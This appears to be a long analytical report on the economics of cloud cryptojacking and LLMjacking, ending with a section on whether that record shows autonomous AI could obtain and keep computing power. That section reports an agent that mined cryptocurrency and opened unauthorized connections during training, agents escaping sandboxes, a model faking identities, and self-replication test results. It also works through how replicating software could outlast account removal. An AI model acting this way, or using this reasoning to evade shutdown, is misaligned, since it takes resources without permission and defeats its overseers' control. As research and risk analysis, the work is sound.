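Parks took more than $3.5 million of computing and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, or about $3.60 of computing for every dollar mined. Armbrust cost his former employer $45,000 and made $7,000, or about $6.40 in losses for every dollar he made.

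The Star (2022) values the computing Ho took at 7.5 million Singapore dollars. He sold only 203 of his 1,468 units of Ether, for about 1,724 Singapore dollars each. At that price, all his Ether was worth about 2.5 million, so the ratio of the computing's value to the Ether's is about 3. Counting only the coins he sold would make it about 21.

### Sysdig's two estimates

Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) gives a much higher ratio of victims' costs to miners' income for TeamTNT, a group that broke into cloud servers to mine Monero and may have been a single person. Sysdig estimated that the group made $8,100 and cost its victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined.

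The $430,000 is an estimate, not a total of victims' bills. Lang (2022) explains in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* that Sysdig's researchers searched TeamTNT's malware for wallet addresses, found ten wallets and traced about 40 Monero to them. They also mined Monero themselves on various AWS instances, at a median cost of about $11,000 per coin. Multiplying that cost by the number of coins gives roughly $430,000.

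The number of coins therefore cancels out of the ratio, and the 53 is $11,000 divided by the price of one Monero in April 2022, about $207. It shows how badly mining Monero pays at AWS's prices, and very little about TeamTNT.

Lang thinks the true damage was probably higher, because TeamTNT must have had wallets that Sysdig didn't find. But the victims' extra spending could have been lower. TeamTNT mostly broke into servers that were already running, and an instance with a fixed hourly price costs its owner no more when a miner is using it. The owner's programs do run more slowly, but that loss doesn't appear on the cloud bill.

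Sysdig also estimated the cost of PurpleUrchin's free accounts. Morin put the cost of each free GitHub account at $15 a month. The free allowance came to about 33 hours, so that is about 45 cents an hour for a small two-core machine. She estimated that the computing needed to earn $137 would cost about $103,000 at GitHub's cheapest paid rate, or about 750 times as much.

Morin also wrote that a miner earning one Monero would cost a provider more than $100,000. TechRadar's *Free cloud dev accounts are being abused for crypto mining* put the coin's price at about $150 at the time, so the provider's cost would be at least 670 times the miner's earnings. This is probably the same calculation with the coin price from a different day. PurpleUrchin was mining other coins, so Monero is only a point of comparison here.

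| Miner | Price of the computing | Value mined | Cost ratio | Basis of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | S$7.5 million | About S$2.5 million, at his sale price | 3 | Criminal case |
| Parks | Over $3.5 million | Nearly $1 million | 3.6 | Criminal case |
| Armbrust | Over $45,000 | Over $7,000 | 6.4 | Criminal case |
| TeamTNT | Over $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 | Test mining on AWS |
| PurpleUrchin | About $103,000 | $137 | 750 | GitHub's price list |

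### Why the ratios differ so much

Much of the difference between the court cases and Sysdig's estimates probably comes from hardware. The three convicted men mined Ether, which suited graphics processors, and Parks is known to have obtained some of those processors. TeamTNT mined Monero on ordinary processors because, as Lang notes, most cloud machines have no graphics processor. A bigger instance without a graphics processor doesn't improve the ratio, since its price rises roughly in line with its mining speed.

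In a 2023 account of attacks on its customers, Microsoft wrote that graphics processors mine far more effectively than any ordinary processor it offers. The best graphics processor for mining at the time, Nvidia's A100, made seven times as many tries per second as the T4, another model that miners often used. But Ethereum had already ended mining by then, and Microsoft compared the two models on a smaller offshoot of it. Ratios as low as 3 or 4 may therefore no longer occur.

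The ratio also changes with coin prices, even when the theft is the same. If mining one Monero still took $11,000 of computing in October 2022, when the coin was worth $150, TeamTNT's ratio would have been 73 instead of 53. Ho's ratio would have been about 5 if the Ether he kept had been worth half as much as the Ether he sold.

PurpleUrchin's ratio is 14 times TeamTNT's, and the fall in Monero's price explains only a factor of about 1.5. Morin doesn't break down the rest, but build services charge for more than the bare machine, the group chose coins with low margins, and restarting the miner for every short job wastes time.

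All five ratios use the price a paying customer would owe, not the provider's actual loss. If the provider spends or forgoes only a share *k* of that price, its own ratio is *k × R*. An otherwise idle machine costs the provider little more than electricity, so *k* is low. If the machines were fully booked and the provider had to turn away paying customers, *k* would be close to 100 percent. Outsiders don't know the real figure. If *k* were 10 percent, Parks would have cost his two providers about $350,000, much less than he earned, while PurpleUrchin's $137 would still have cost more than $10,000.

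### Who gets the bill

AWS's customer agreement, updated in June 2026, makes customers responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. AWS may charge interest of 1.5 percent a month on late payments. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* tells customers to contact its support staff to appeal a charge. The staff sometimes waive most of the charges a hijacker runs up but still expect the customer to pay the rest.

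When a customer buys Azure through a reseller, the reseller is liable for the customer's fraudulent purchases and unpaid bills. Microsoft may credit up to the first 30 days of charges on a hijacked account, but only once per customer and at its own discretion. To qualify, all of the reseller's administrators must have had multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, when the fraud began. The reseller must also apply within 60 days of the first fraudulent use, and this deadline applies even if nobody has noticed the fraud by then.

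This exception covers only fraud since April 2023. In *Azure compromised account*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Chris (2023) describes an earlier case in which an intruder ran up more than $50,000 in charges in three days and Microsoft refused a refund, citing its policy for resellers. Microsoft's side of the dispute isn't public.

Large organizations are victims too. FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking* reports that an intruder guessed the password of an administrator account in a test environment at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and ran up about $500,000 in Azure charges. USAID began continuously monitoring its cloud security alerts only after the attack. FedScoop doesn't report whether Microsoft refunded any of the money.

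If a thief opens an account under a false name, a court can order him to repay the provider, but the order helps only if he still has the money.

Honest users can end up paying for free-tier abuse. Morin expected higher expenses to lead to higher prices for legitimate customers. Her colleague Clark told TechTarget that build services would start charging more or withdraw their free plans, which several had already done.

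### Google's credits for undetected mining

Google Cloud has gone further than AWS or Microsoft by promising in advance to cover some hijacking losses. Under its *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, a customer can claim up to $1 million in any 12 months for mining that Google failed to detect. Google pays in cloud credits that expire after a year. It was still inviting customers to join the program in September 2026.

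The conditions exclude many victims. Customers need one of the two higher tiers of Google's security product, and the program covers only ordinary instances running Linux, not Windows machines or Google's container services. It would not have covered the container half of a campaign like the one AWS saw in November 2025. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* also requires customers to switch on detection for every project and have a security team continuously watch the mailbox for warnings. Google explains that miners often strike at night, on weekends and on holidays.

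Customers must file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack, so anyone who first learns of the mining from a monthly invoice may miss the deadline. Google can change or end the program with 30 days' notice.

The credits cover only the costs before Google's first warning, so the customer pays for any mining that continues until someone reads the warning and stops the miners. In the invented case of the 50 hijacked instances, Google would refund about $42 of the $770 bill, for the 50 minutes of mining before the unread warning.

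Google can also meet its obligation with a warning that doesn't mention mining, such as an alert that a credential has leaked or that a long-unused service account has become active. If such an alert arrives before the first miner starts, Google apparently owes nothing.

SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that its approach "puts our skin in the game". That is true to a point, because every miner Google misses can now cost it money. But the terms give Google more reason to warn than to block. An extra warning costs it almost nothing and limits what it has to refund, while it could lose a customer by blocking a real business.

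### When tolerating a miner is cheaper

A provider that suspects an account has to weigh two possible losses. Let *p* be the probability that the account really is mining without permission, *L* the loss the provider avoids by stopping a miner and *B* the loss it suffers by blocking an honest customer. Blocking pays when

*p × L > (1 − p) × B*, or *p > B / (L + B)*

Suppose a provider loses $5,000 in future profit when an honest customer is wrongly blocked and leaves. If a miner on idle machines would cost the provider only $100, blocking an account makes financial sense only when the provider is more than 98 percent sure it is mining. If the miner would cost $10,000, being more than 33 percent sure is enough. When miners are rare, fewer than a tenth of even a good detector's alerts may be correct, so a provider can sensibly leave many suspicious accounts running until it has more evidence.

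Hijacked accounts further weaken the provider's incentive to block mining. If the victim pays the bill, the provider has sold computing at its normal price and may profit from the theft. The provider has no financial reason to consider the victim's loss unless it refunds the charges or fears losing the customer. A provider that considers only its own costs will therefore block too rarely, even if it calculates those costs correctly.

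But providers do lose money to miners. Ho and Parks together took almost $9 million of computing. AWS's agreement allows it to bill early when it suspects fraud or doubts that a customer will pay, which suggests that unpaid bills cost it money. Refunds shift some of the victims' losses to the provider. Providers also don't always have idle capacity, especially in graphics processors, which miners prefer and many paying customers also want. Morin points out that widespread abuse could slow down the service for paying customers.

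These costs give providers a good reason to act against false names and free-tier abuse, where they bear the loss themselves, but a weaker reason to act against hijacking. This fits how providers have arranged their checks. They apply sign-up, payment and quota checks to everyone but leave much of the monitoring to the customer. Another, innocent explanation is that a customer knows better than AWS whether 280 new instances are a mistake.

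Providers don't act only on their immediate financial interest, either. Microsoft warned USAID about the intruder even though it could bill the agency for everything he used.

### Why nobody has a credible total

No credible estimate of losses for the whole industry seems to exist. Sysdig called the full impact of TeamTNT and similar groups "unknowable". The individual bills mentioned so far, including one of more than $300,000 that Microsoft reported in 2023, total about $10 million, excluding the Ukrainian police's estimate of damage. The Ho and Parks cases account for nine-tenths of that total, a share that reflects which cases become public more than how losses are distributed among victims.

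The ratio of computing costs to mining income varies too widely to estimate total losses from miners' known income. A million dollars of mined coins could represent $3 million of computing at Ho's ratio or $750 million at PurpleUrchin's. Monero's secrecy also hides much of the income. For the first Ukrainian suspect, OCCRP reports nearly $2 million of mining and large bills for the account holders, but it doesn't give the size of those bills.

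Security vendors' counts of blocked mining attempts don't measure how much victims lose. A blocked attempt costs the victim little or nothing. If one person's program tries 10,000 machines a day for a month and fails every time, a vendor could count 300,000 attempts with no mining. An intruder who signs in once with a valid password may add nothing to the count and still run up a $500,000 bill. The count also rises when the vendor gains customers or improves its detector, even if mining hasn't increased. It can also combine cloud instances, which are billed by the hour, with office computers, where the victim pays for electricity instead.

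Providers could estimate the losses much better from their own records by adding up the charges they waive for hijacked customers, the fraudulent bills they never collect and the free computing they trace to miners. The total would still leave out what customers paid without noticing.

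## Theft of access to AI models

Since at least 2024, thieves have also used stolen cloud credentials to run large language models (LLMs), the AI programs behind chatbots and coding agents, at the account holder's expense. Sysdig named this LLMjacking. It can cost a victim far more per hour than mining, and it lacks most of the signs that reveal mining.

### How LLMjacking differs from mining

LLMs need expensive graphics processors, so many companies use a provider's copy of a model instead of running their own. The company's software sends a request, known as a call, and the provider's machines run the model and return the output. The provider charges for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the input and output. AWS offers this service as Amazon Bedrock. A stolen AWS credential that lets an attacker start instances may also let them call models.

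A miner has to install software on a machine and keep it connected to a mining pool. Someone who steals model access can skip both steps. The thief sends calls to the same address as legitimate customers, and the provider's machines do the work. He wants either the output, such as working code or a phishing email, or money from reselling the access. According to OpsMatters' *What Is LLMjacking?* (2026), AI workloads blend into normal traffic, which can make this theft harder to detect than other kinds.

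Economics are also less useful for detecting stolen model access than for detecting cryptomining. Mining at list price looks suspicious because it loses money, but a provider's best customers routinely pay list price to call a model.

### Google's cases from 2026

The largest published set of cases is in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote with Mandiant and published on November 2. Mandiant had responded to incidents across several cloud and model providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific and worked in finance, retail, technology and transportation. In several cases the intruder switched on model services that the victim had never used.

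*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the study's main figures: fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and cumulative charges reached $1 million at some organizations "before access was revoked". In 2024, Sysdig estimated that an attack using the best models could cost over $100,000 a day, as CyberInsider reported. Google's figures are charges that victims incurred, whereas Sysdig's was an estimate of potential cost, like its estimates for mining.

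One intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) connects these calls to a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim. If the whole bill came from those eight hours, the victim was charged about $125,000 an hour, or almost $2 per call. That would be expensive for a chatbot's answer but is possible for a coding agent, which may send a long file or an entire conversation with each call.

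The bill probably took longer than eight hours to build up. If any victim had lost nearly $1 million in that time, Google would surely have used that as its single-day figure, rather than an amount "exceeding $100,000". At $100,000 a day, $1 million takes ten days. The $125,000 an hour is best read as an upper limit. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* gives a much higher rate, with costs reaching "six digits in six minutes", which would mean at least $1 million an hour. But the passage it quotes from the study says only that one group "quickly" ran up more than $100,000.

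The study's figures also don't show the detection lag, because the time until someone revokes access includes both that lag and the containment time. A victim could have noticed on the first day and then needed a week to find every stolen key. An AI consultant quoted by Tredger says the same bills mounted up "before anyone noticed", which is a claim about the detection lag alone.

### When the alarm is hours late

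Google contrasts these spikes with the "gradual" costs of cryptojacking. That contrast fits Charles Parks, who took about $14,000 of computing a day, or $600 an hour. It fits Ho Jun Jia less well, because he averaged about $56,000 a day at AWS, more than half of Google's single-day figure. But Ho had to persuade AWS to give him that much computing, while someone with a stolen key can use the access to models that a company already has.

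The table shows how much a thief could spend in the 8 to 12 hours between two updates of AWS's budget figures.

| Case | Average rate per hour | Bill after 8 hours | Bill after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | $600 | $4,800 | $7,200 |
| Model access at $100,000 a day | $4,200 | $33,000 | $50,000 |
| Nearly $1 million in eight hours (upper limit) | $125,000 | $1 million | $1.5 million |

A budget alarm would have been useful against Parks, whose scheme lasted eight months, but a thief working at the fastest rate in the table could finish before the first alarm arrived.

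A hard spending limit has the same weakness if it relies on late figures. A thief spending $125,000 an hour would reach a $10,000 limit in about five minutes, but if the figures were eight hours old, he could spend $1 million before the software reacted. A quota on calls or tokens avoids the problem because the provider's software can count each call as it arrives, without waiting to work out the price.

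The study recommends spending caps and quotas for individual models. It also advises customers to restrict which models each key can use and how much. If a shop restricts its customer service program's key to the one cheap model and 1,000 calls an hour that the program needs, a thief who steals the key can get no more than that. The whole account also needs a limit. One intruder got around limits on how fast a single identity could make calls by repeatedly creating new identities, much as freejackers open new accounts.

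A strict limit hurts honest customers whose use suddenly grows. If a company's new AI product becomes popular overnight, the company's own cap could shut it off. That may be why the hard limits that AWS and Google recently introduced are optional and cover only some accounts or services. Neither company seems to have published how much money these limits have saved. Google's offer to refund customers for undetected mining doesn't cover stolen model access.

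If a thief uses someone's flat-rate AI plan, such as one that costs $100 a month, the subscriber loses some or all of his monthly allowance but owes nothing more unless he has agreed to pay for extra use. The huge bills come from accounts where the customer pays for every token.

### Resale at $60 a month

Someone selling stolen model access must find buyers willing to deal with a thief, whereas a cryptominer can sell coins on an open market at the same price as everyone else. A market for stolen access has developed, with middlemen that Google calls "LLM Mixers". They pool many stolen keys behind one gateway, measure each customer's usage and hide where the calls come from. Muncaster reports that some groups now specialize in breaking in and others in selling.

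One service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, according to Tredger, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. Google believes the service needs stolen keys to profit, and links it to the intruder who made the 500,000 calls. At $60 each, the service would have needed almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the nearly $1 million that the intruder's victim was charged. The thief's income is therefore a poor guide to the victim's loss, as it is in mining.

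Techzine describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that the firm Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026. Pillar's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, logged 35,000 attack sessions. Red Sky Alliance reports that the associated marketplace resold access to more than 30 model providers. The session count indicates attackers' interest but doesn't measure losses, because attacks on decoys don't add to any customer's bill.

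Cyber Security News reports that a service called Poison Claude resells access to Anthropic's models at a large discount. Researchers at Okta, a company that makes login software, suspect that the service runs on cloud accounts opened under false names to collect free credits. Its customers probably include people in China who can't legally buy access and may care more about getting it than about the discount.

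Reselling access to AI models could undermine one of the more promising defenses against freejacking, which is to impose a small cost on opening each account. Suppose a reseller can spend a $300 trial credit on models and sells the access at a tenth of its list price. He would make $30 per account, hundreds of times what PurpleUrchin made, and could afford to buy a new phone number for each account.

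Pooling also limits what a provider achieves by revoking a key. Revocation ends the victim's charges if the thief has no other way into the account, but the reseller can send his customers' calls through the next key. Google can intervene earlier, before a thief uses a key, because it automatically disables service account keys that it finds in public. Public GitHub repositories were one source of stolen credentials in Google's cases. But the company doesn't seem to have published how many thefts this practice prevents.

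### An AI gateway used for mining

In June 2026, mining and attempted model theft occurred at the same customer. A report by the British security company Darktrace, reproduced in KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, describes an AWS instance that ran an AI gateway, a program through which a company's other software reaches AI models. The gateway had permission to use Amazon Bedrock. On June 12 the instance downloaded what appeared to be a Monero miner and within minutes was repeatedly contacting a mining pool.

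Darktrace's software raised an alert because of the destination and number of the instance's connections, and because the instance had not behaved this way before. Darktrace's analysts warned the customer, and somebody then shut the instance down. Darktrace didn't publish how long it took to detect or contain the intrusion. It also couldn't confirm how the intruder got in, though strangers had been trying to guess the instance's login.

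The intruder had taken over an AI gateway that could call expensive models, and used it to mine cryptocurrency. He may have been running a script that installs a miner on any machine it can enter. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) quotes Sean Malone, the security chief of another company, who thinks the break-in follows a pattern familiar since at least 2018 and that the gateway matters only because it concentrates so many permissions in one place. The case is probably not unique. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz also recorded mining in a 90-day test with decoy AI services.

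The next day, someone using a different identity in the same customer's AWS environment tried to list and call Bedrock's models. The calls failed, and Darktrace doesn't explain why. Its software had flagged the miner for other reasons, but it flagged this user because the requests came from Vietnam instead of the usual Amazon addresses, and because one was of a type the account had not made in at least three months. Darktrace found too little evidence to connect the two incidents.

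### React2Keys: a theft partly funded by its victims

On November 30, 2026, the security firm CloudSEK's *React2Keys* described a much larger theft of credentials. The thief exploited a year-old flaw in software for building websites and took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, which most reports take to be servers. The victims were connected to at least 400 organizations. The main run lasted from November 9 to 19, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026). CloudSEK took its figures from the thief's logs and tools, which makes them more reliable than most estimates by security firms.

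IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports that the thief used stolen logins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run models on the victims' subscriptions, and used stolen cloud accounts to search for new victims. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) claims that the victims paid for most of the campaign. There is good evidence that victims paid for some of the computing, but IntelFusions doesn't give the cost breakdown needed to show that they paid for most of the campaign.

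An operation that uses stolen computing to find more can in principle grow by itself, but only if each stolen account leads, on average, to more than one further usable account before somebody closes it. Neither IntelFusions nor ThreatRoundup gives that number, and ten days is a short time to see such growth.

Less is known about who or what ran the campaign than about its scale. CloudSEK calls it "fully automated" and AI-powered. ThreatRoundup, summarizing the same research, calls it "largely automated, AI-assisted" and attributes it to an unnamed operator who wanted money. According to Nexo Causal's *Campanha React2Keys usa IA para roubar credenciais de 400 organizações* (2026), CloudSEK did not identify the AI models involved or what they did at each stage. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the goal or ran the campaign independently.

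Automation doesn't prove that AI was making decisions, because ordinary scripts can do the same work. Cybersecurity Dive describes another campaign that exploited the same flaw, in which a harvesting tool did everything once the thieves had identified a target. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports a third, in which AI agents helped an operator fix and refine his tools. Panwar, writing for CloudSEK, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a fleet of AI coding agents as a hacking crew. AI evidently did more in some of these operations than in others, but a person clearly directed the last two.

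React2Keys also shows a weak approval step. Some AWS customers must submit a form describing their intended use before they can call Anthropic's models on Bedrock. The thief had a script that submitted the form with the stolen credentials, though IntelFusions doesn't report whether AWS then granted access. The form has the same flaw as the approval of Parks's imaginary school, because both depend on what the applicant chooses to write.

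### Which miner checks still work

The laboratory detectors for cryptominers look for signs of one repeated calculation or of contact with a mining pool. A thief who calls an AI model through the provider's own service leaves neither sign. Checks on account behavior apply more generally because they don't depend on what the thief wants to compute.

| Sign of abuse | Mining | Stolen access to a provider's models |
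|---|---|---|
| Contact with a mining pool | Usually | No |
| Unusual calculation on the machine | Yes | No, the same models run for honest customers |
| Sign-in from an unusual place | Often | Often |
| New service or many new machines | Common with hijacked accounts | Only if the victim wasn't already using models |
| Jump in spending | Yes | Yes, sometimes within hours |

The Darktrace case fits this division. Contact with a mining pool revealed the miner, but only the account's unusual behavior revealed the attempt to call models. This is a single case, and the calls failed. None of the reports on Google's study gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate for LLMjacking, so it is unknown whether account checks catch most thieves or only the careless ones.

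False alerts are also harder to remove. CryptoCatch could check a mining alert by contacting the suspected pool, but there is no third party to contact about a suspicious call to a model. The provider has to ask the account holder or read the calls, which may contain the customer's confidential work.

Asking the account holder for confirmation is practical for rare events, such as activating a new model service. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation of model services as a critical incident. Suppose a provider has 100,000 business customers and each activates a new model service twice a year. The provider would need about 550 confirmations a day, and software could request them through a contact the customer registered earlier. These requests would have interrupted the intruders in Google's study who switched on services their victims had never used, unless the intruders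 also controlled that contact.

It wouldn't protect companies that already use models heavily, because they can have access stolen without noticing. In most published cases, the bill became enormous. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the React2Keys thief was stockpiling valuable credentials. Someone with 5,000 working keys could take $20 of model use a month from each, or $100,000 a month in total, and a company that normally spends $5,000 a month on models would see its bill rise by only 0.4 percent.

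## Whether the mining record applies to autonomous AI software

The people behind the thefts described so far meant to steal, even when scripts or AI agents did most of the work. In at least one case, however, an AI agent began mining without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the incident in its account of how the team trained a coding agent called ROME.

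### An agent that mined without being asked

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks many times and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. ROME ran code in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptomining.

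Staff first took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself. It had diverted graphics processors from training to mining and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer, neither of which its tasks required.

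The paper doesn't say how much the agent mined, for how long, or how quickly the firewall detected it. Some press reports claimed the agent had reasoned that it needed more resources, but the passage about the incident contains no such reasoning. The team calls the behavior an "instrumental" side effect of training, which suggests that the agent mined as a means to some other end. That may be right, but the team doesn't show what the end was. Public code presumably includes many mining scripts, and a model trained on it could have run one without any plan for the proceeds.

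ROME also didn't obtain any new computing. Its trainers had already rented the processors and given it access to machines, so the case tests monitoring but not sign-up, payment or quota checks. Monitoring worked, at least in part because mining traffic is recognizable. If the agent had used the same processors to run a second copy of itself, there would have been no mining traffic to detect, although its attempts to reach the internal network might still have set off the alarm.

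The staff took the alarm seriously but looked for the wrong culprit. Changing passwords or closing a gap in the network keeps an intruder out but does little if the next training run can start the mining again.

### The argument by analogy

ROME is a single case, and a poor guide to what would happen if AI software tried to get computing from a cloud provider that had not already granted it. The mining record covers that situation much better, but only by analogy. The argument goes roughly like this:

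1. Individuals running simple scripts got past cloud providers' automated checks for months.
2. AI agents can do what those scripts and individuals did.
3. So the same checks will not reliably stop AI agents from obtaining computing power.

The first premise is true but covers less than it seems to. Charles Parks's script only ran the miners, while he dealt with the providers himself. The PurpleUrchin group fits the premise better, because its programs also opened the accounts. But those were small free accounts, and nobody has shown that the same programs could have obtained the millions of dollars' worth of computing that Parks and Ho Jun Jia got by lying.

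Much also depends on the word "reliably". Software that can try again and again doesn't need a check to fail often. If a check stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* gets through is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

That is 63 percent after 100 attempts and over 99.9 percent after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a provider that has caught an applicant once may recognize the same phone number, card or writing style the next time. A provider with a mediocre check may therefore be safer than one with a very good check, if only the first can connect the attempts.

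### What AI models can already do

Researchers have tested parts of the second premise. An early example is *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute. The tests split self-replication, in which a program copies itself onto new machines and keeps the copies running, into smaller skills. One task was to sign up for a simulated AWS account, which included entering the codes sent by email and text message.

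The models did well at navigating providers' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and handling cryptocurrency. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at an identity check that required a selfie and a matching photo of an ID card, and some of the cards they produced were crude computer drawings. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. At the hardest setting, this was true of only nine groups.

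These skills improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models on 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The models remained better at obtaining money and computing power than at keeping a copy running, and the institute thought them unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

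In May 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could break into vulnerable test machines and set up a working copy of an openly available model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released less than a year earlier. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model running on a single A100 graphics processor, copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on why AI agents may struggle to pay for computing, reports that the copies could repeat the process and that one run passed through four machines in under three hours.

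Palisade's test machines had known kinds of vulnerability and no security team watching them, and the agents never had to open an account or pay a bill. One expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered the speed of improvement the new part of the result, which seems right. A success rate on deliberately weak machines doesn't carry over to well-defended ones, but a jump from 6 to 81 percent within a year makes it unwise to rely on any weakness found in the agents in 2025.

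The failed identity check is probably the most important of those weaknesses for cloud providers. The AI Security Institute expected it to fade as models became better at generating images. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported in September 2026 that this OpenAI model had created fake identities while attacking targets outside its assigned task. Other AI models simulated the entire environment, and the institute had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks. The result therefore shows that the model will try to pass as somebody else, but not that a real provider would believe it.

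Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside simulations. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of their sandboxes, though it objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person. In a small number of test runs at the AI Security Institute, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened.

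The closest thing to a field test of the second premise came that autumn, although a person had set the goal. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that spent two weeks trying to steal credentials for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, from the AI company Perplexity. In another of the attacker's campaigns, a single agent gave itself 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Perplexity logged 37 lines of attack that the agent had marked as dead ends, and the agent returned to 19 of them in later tasks.

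Against Perplexity, the agent used more than 40 throwaway email accounts and about 290 network addresses, which is more persistence than most human intruders would show. The company's software blocked every attempt and alerted its security team. At another company, the agent found a customer's working credential and used it to take control of that customer's workspace. The outcome depended on the target, much as a human hijacker's success depends on whether a customer has left a credential exposed.

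By late 2026, the second premise holds for much of what miners did. AI agents can open accounts when the checks are light, run servers, break into weak machines and use stolen credentials. No agent in these tests persuaded a provider to extend millions of dollars of credit, or kept a cloud account for months while people tried to remove it.

### Why the software might not last

The main argument against the analogy is that the miners' access did not last. The record could just as well be read as showing that unauthorized computing is hard to keep, even if it is easy to get. The large known mining schemes all ended, Ho and Parks both lost accounts, and even PurpleUrchin had to keep opening new ones.

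A miner can tolerate losing an account because he keeps the coins he has already mined and can take a week off before opening another. AI software that loses every machine it runs on stops and can't restart itself. It would therefore need uninterrupted access to machines, which even the most successful miners had only on and off.

Autonomous AI software would also need better hardware, because a capable model normally requires graphics processors with a lot of memory. Providers guard these more carefully than ordinary machines, and Google's free trials exclude them. An unexplained group of these processors is more likely to attract attention than a few dozen small instances running at night.

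Experience with AI agents so far fits this view. According to Сизов, engineers have limited the damage in this year's incidents by turning the models off. Agents have broken into other systems and out of their own, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes both from a full escape, which he still calls hypothetical. Sourbut helped develop RepliBench and has no obvious reason to play down the danger. Perplexity's staff found the agent that attacked the company while the attack was still going on, because it made about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes and its operator's own server left more than 10,000 files open to anyone.

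### Failures that stay hidden and accounts that come back

Every known scheme ended, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because schemes often become known when they end. Court files and company reports both leave out miners nobody has noticed.

This reply is weak on its own, since anyone could defend any claim by appealing to unseen cases. It is most plausible for small thefts. A scheme the size of Ho's could stay hidden only if the victim didn't notice losing millions of dollars, but Joshua Armbrust cost his former employer about $250 a day for up to six months. The small Qwen model in Palisade's test needed only one graphics processor, which would cost $96 a day to run around the clock at an assumed price of $4 an hour.

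The other reply is that short-lived accounts don't matter much if the software can replace them. As with free accounts, faster suspension reduces the number in use, but not to zero. For AI software, the chance that all its accounts fail together matters most, and that chance falls very quickly as the number of accounts grows.

Suppose an account lasts two days on average, and a surviving copy needs one day on average to replace each account it loses. (Both figures are invented.) If accounts fail at random and independently, the average time until none is left is as follows:

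| Accounts the software tries to keep | Average time until all are gone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days |
| 5 | About 2 months |
| 10 | About 17 years |

By this calculation, going from five accounts to ten changes the software from a nuisance to something close to permanent, even if no single account survives longer. But the calculation fails if one account leads investigators to the others. Repeated techniques exposed the intruder in the November 2025 campaign at AWS, and a shared payment card could do the same. If a provider closed all ten accounts in one afternoon, the software would be gone that day instead of lasting the calculated 17 years. Copies spread over several providers would be harder to remove together, because those companies would have to share information about a customer within hours.

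Losing the last graphics processor does not have to be final either. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that such software could download an openly available model again from a public library. It would need only a small program on a cheap machine, and miners have kept machines like that for years without anyone noticing.

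Zhou and Freeman also question whether the software needs a cloud provider. They think small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices. A model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got itself running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. In a simplified test, the model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, notes that the devices could be entered without a password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound.

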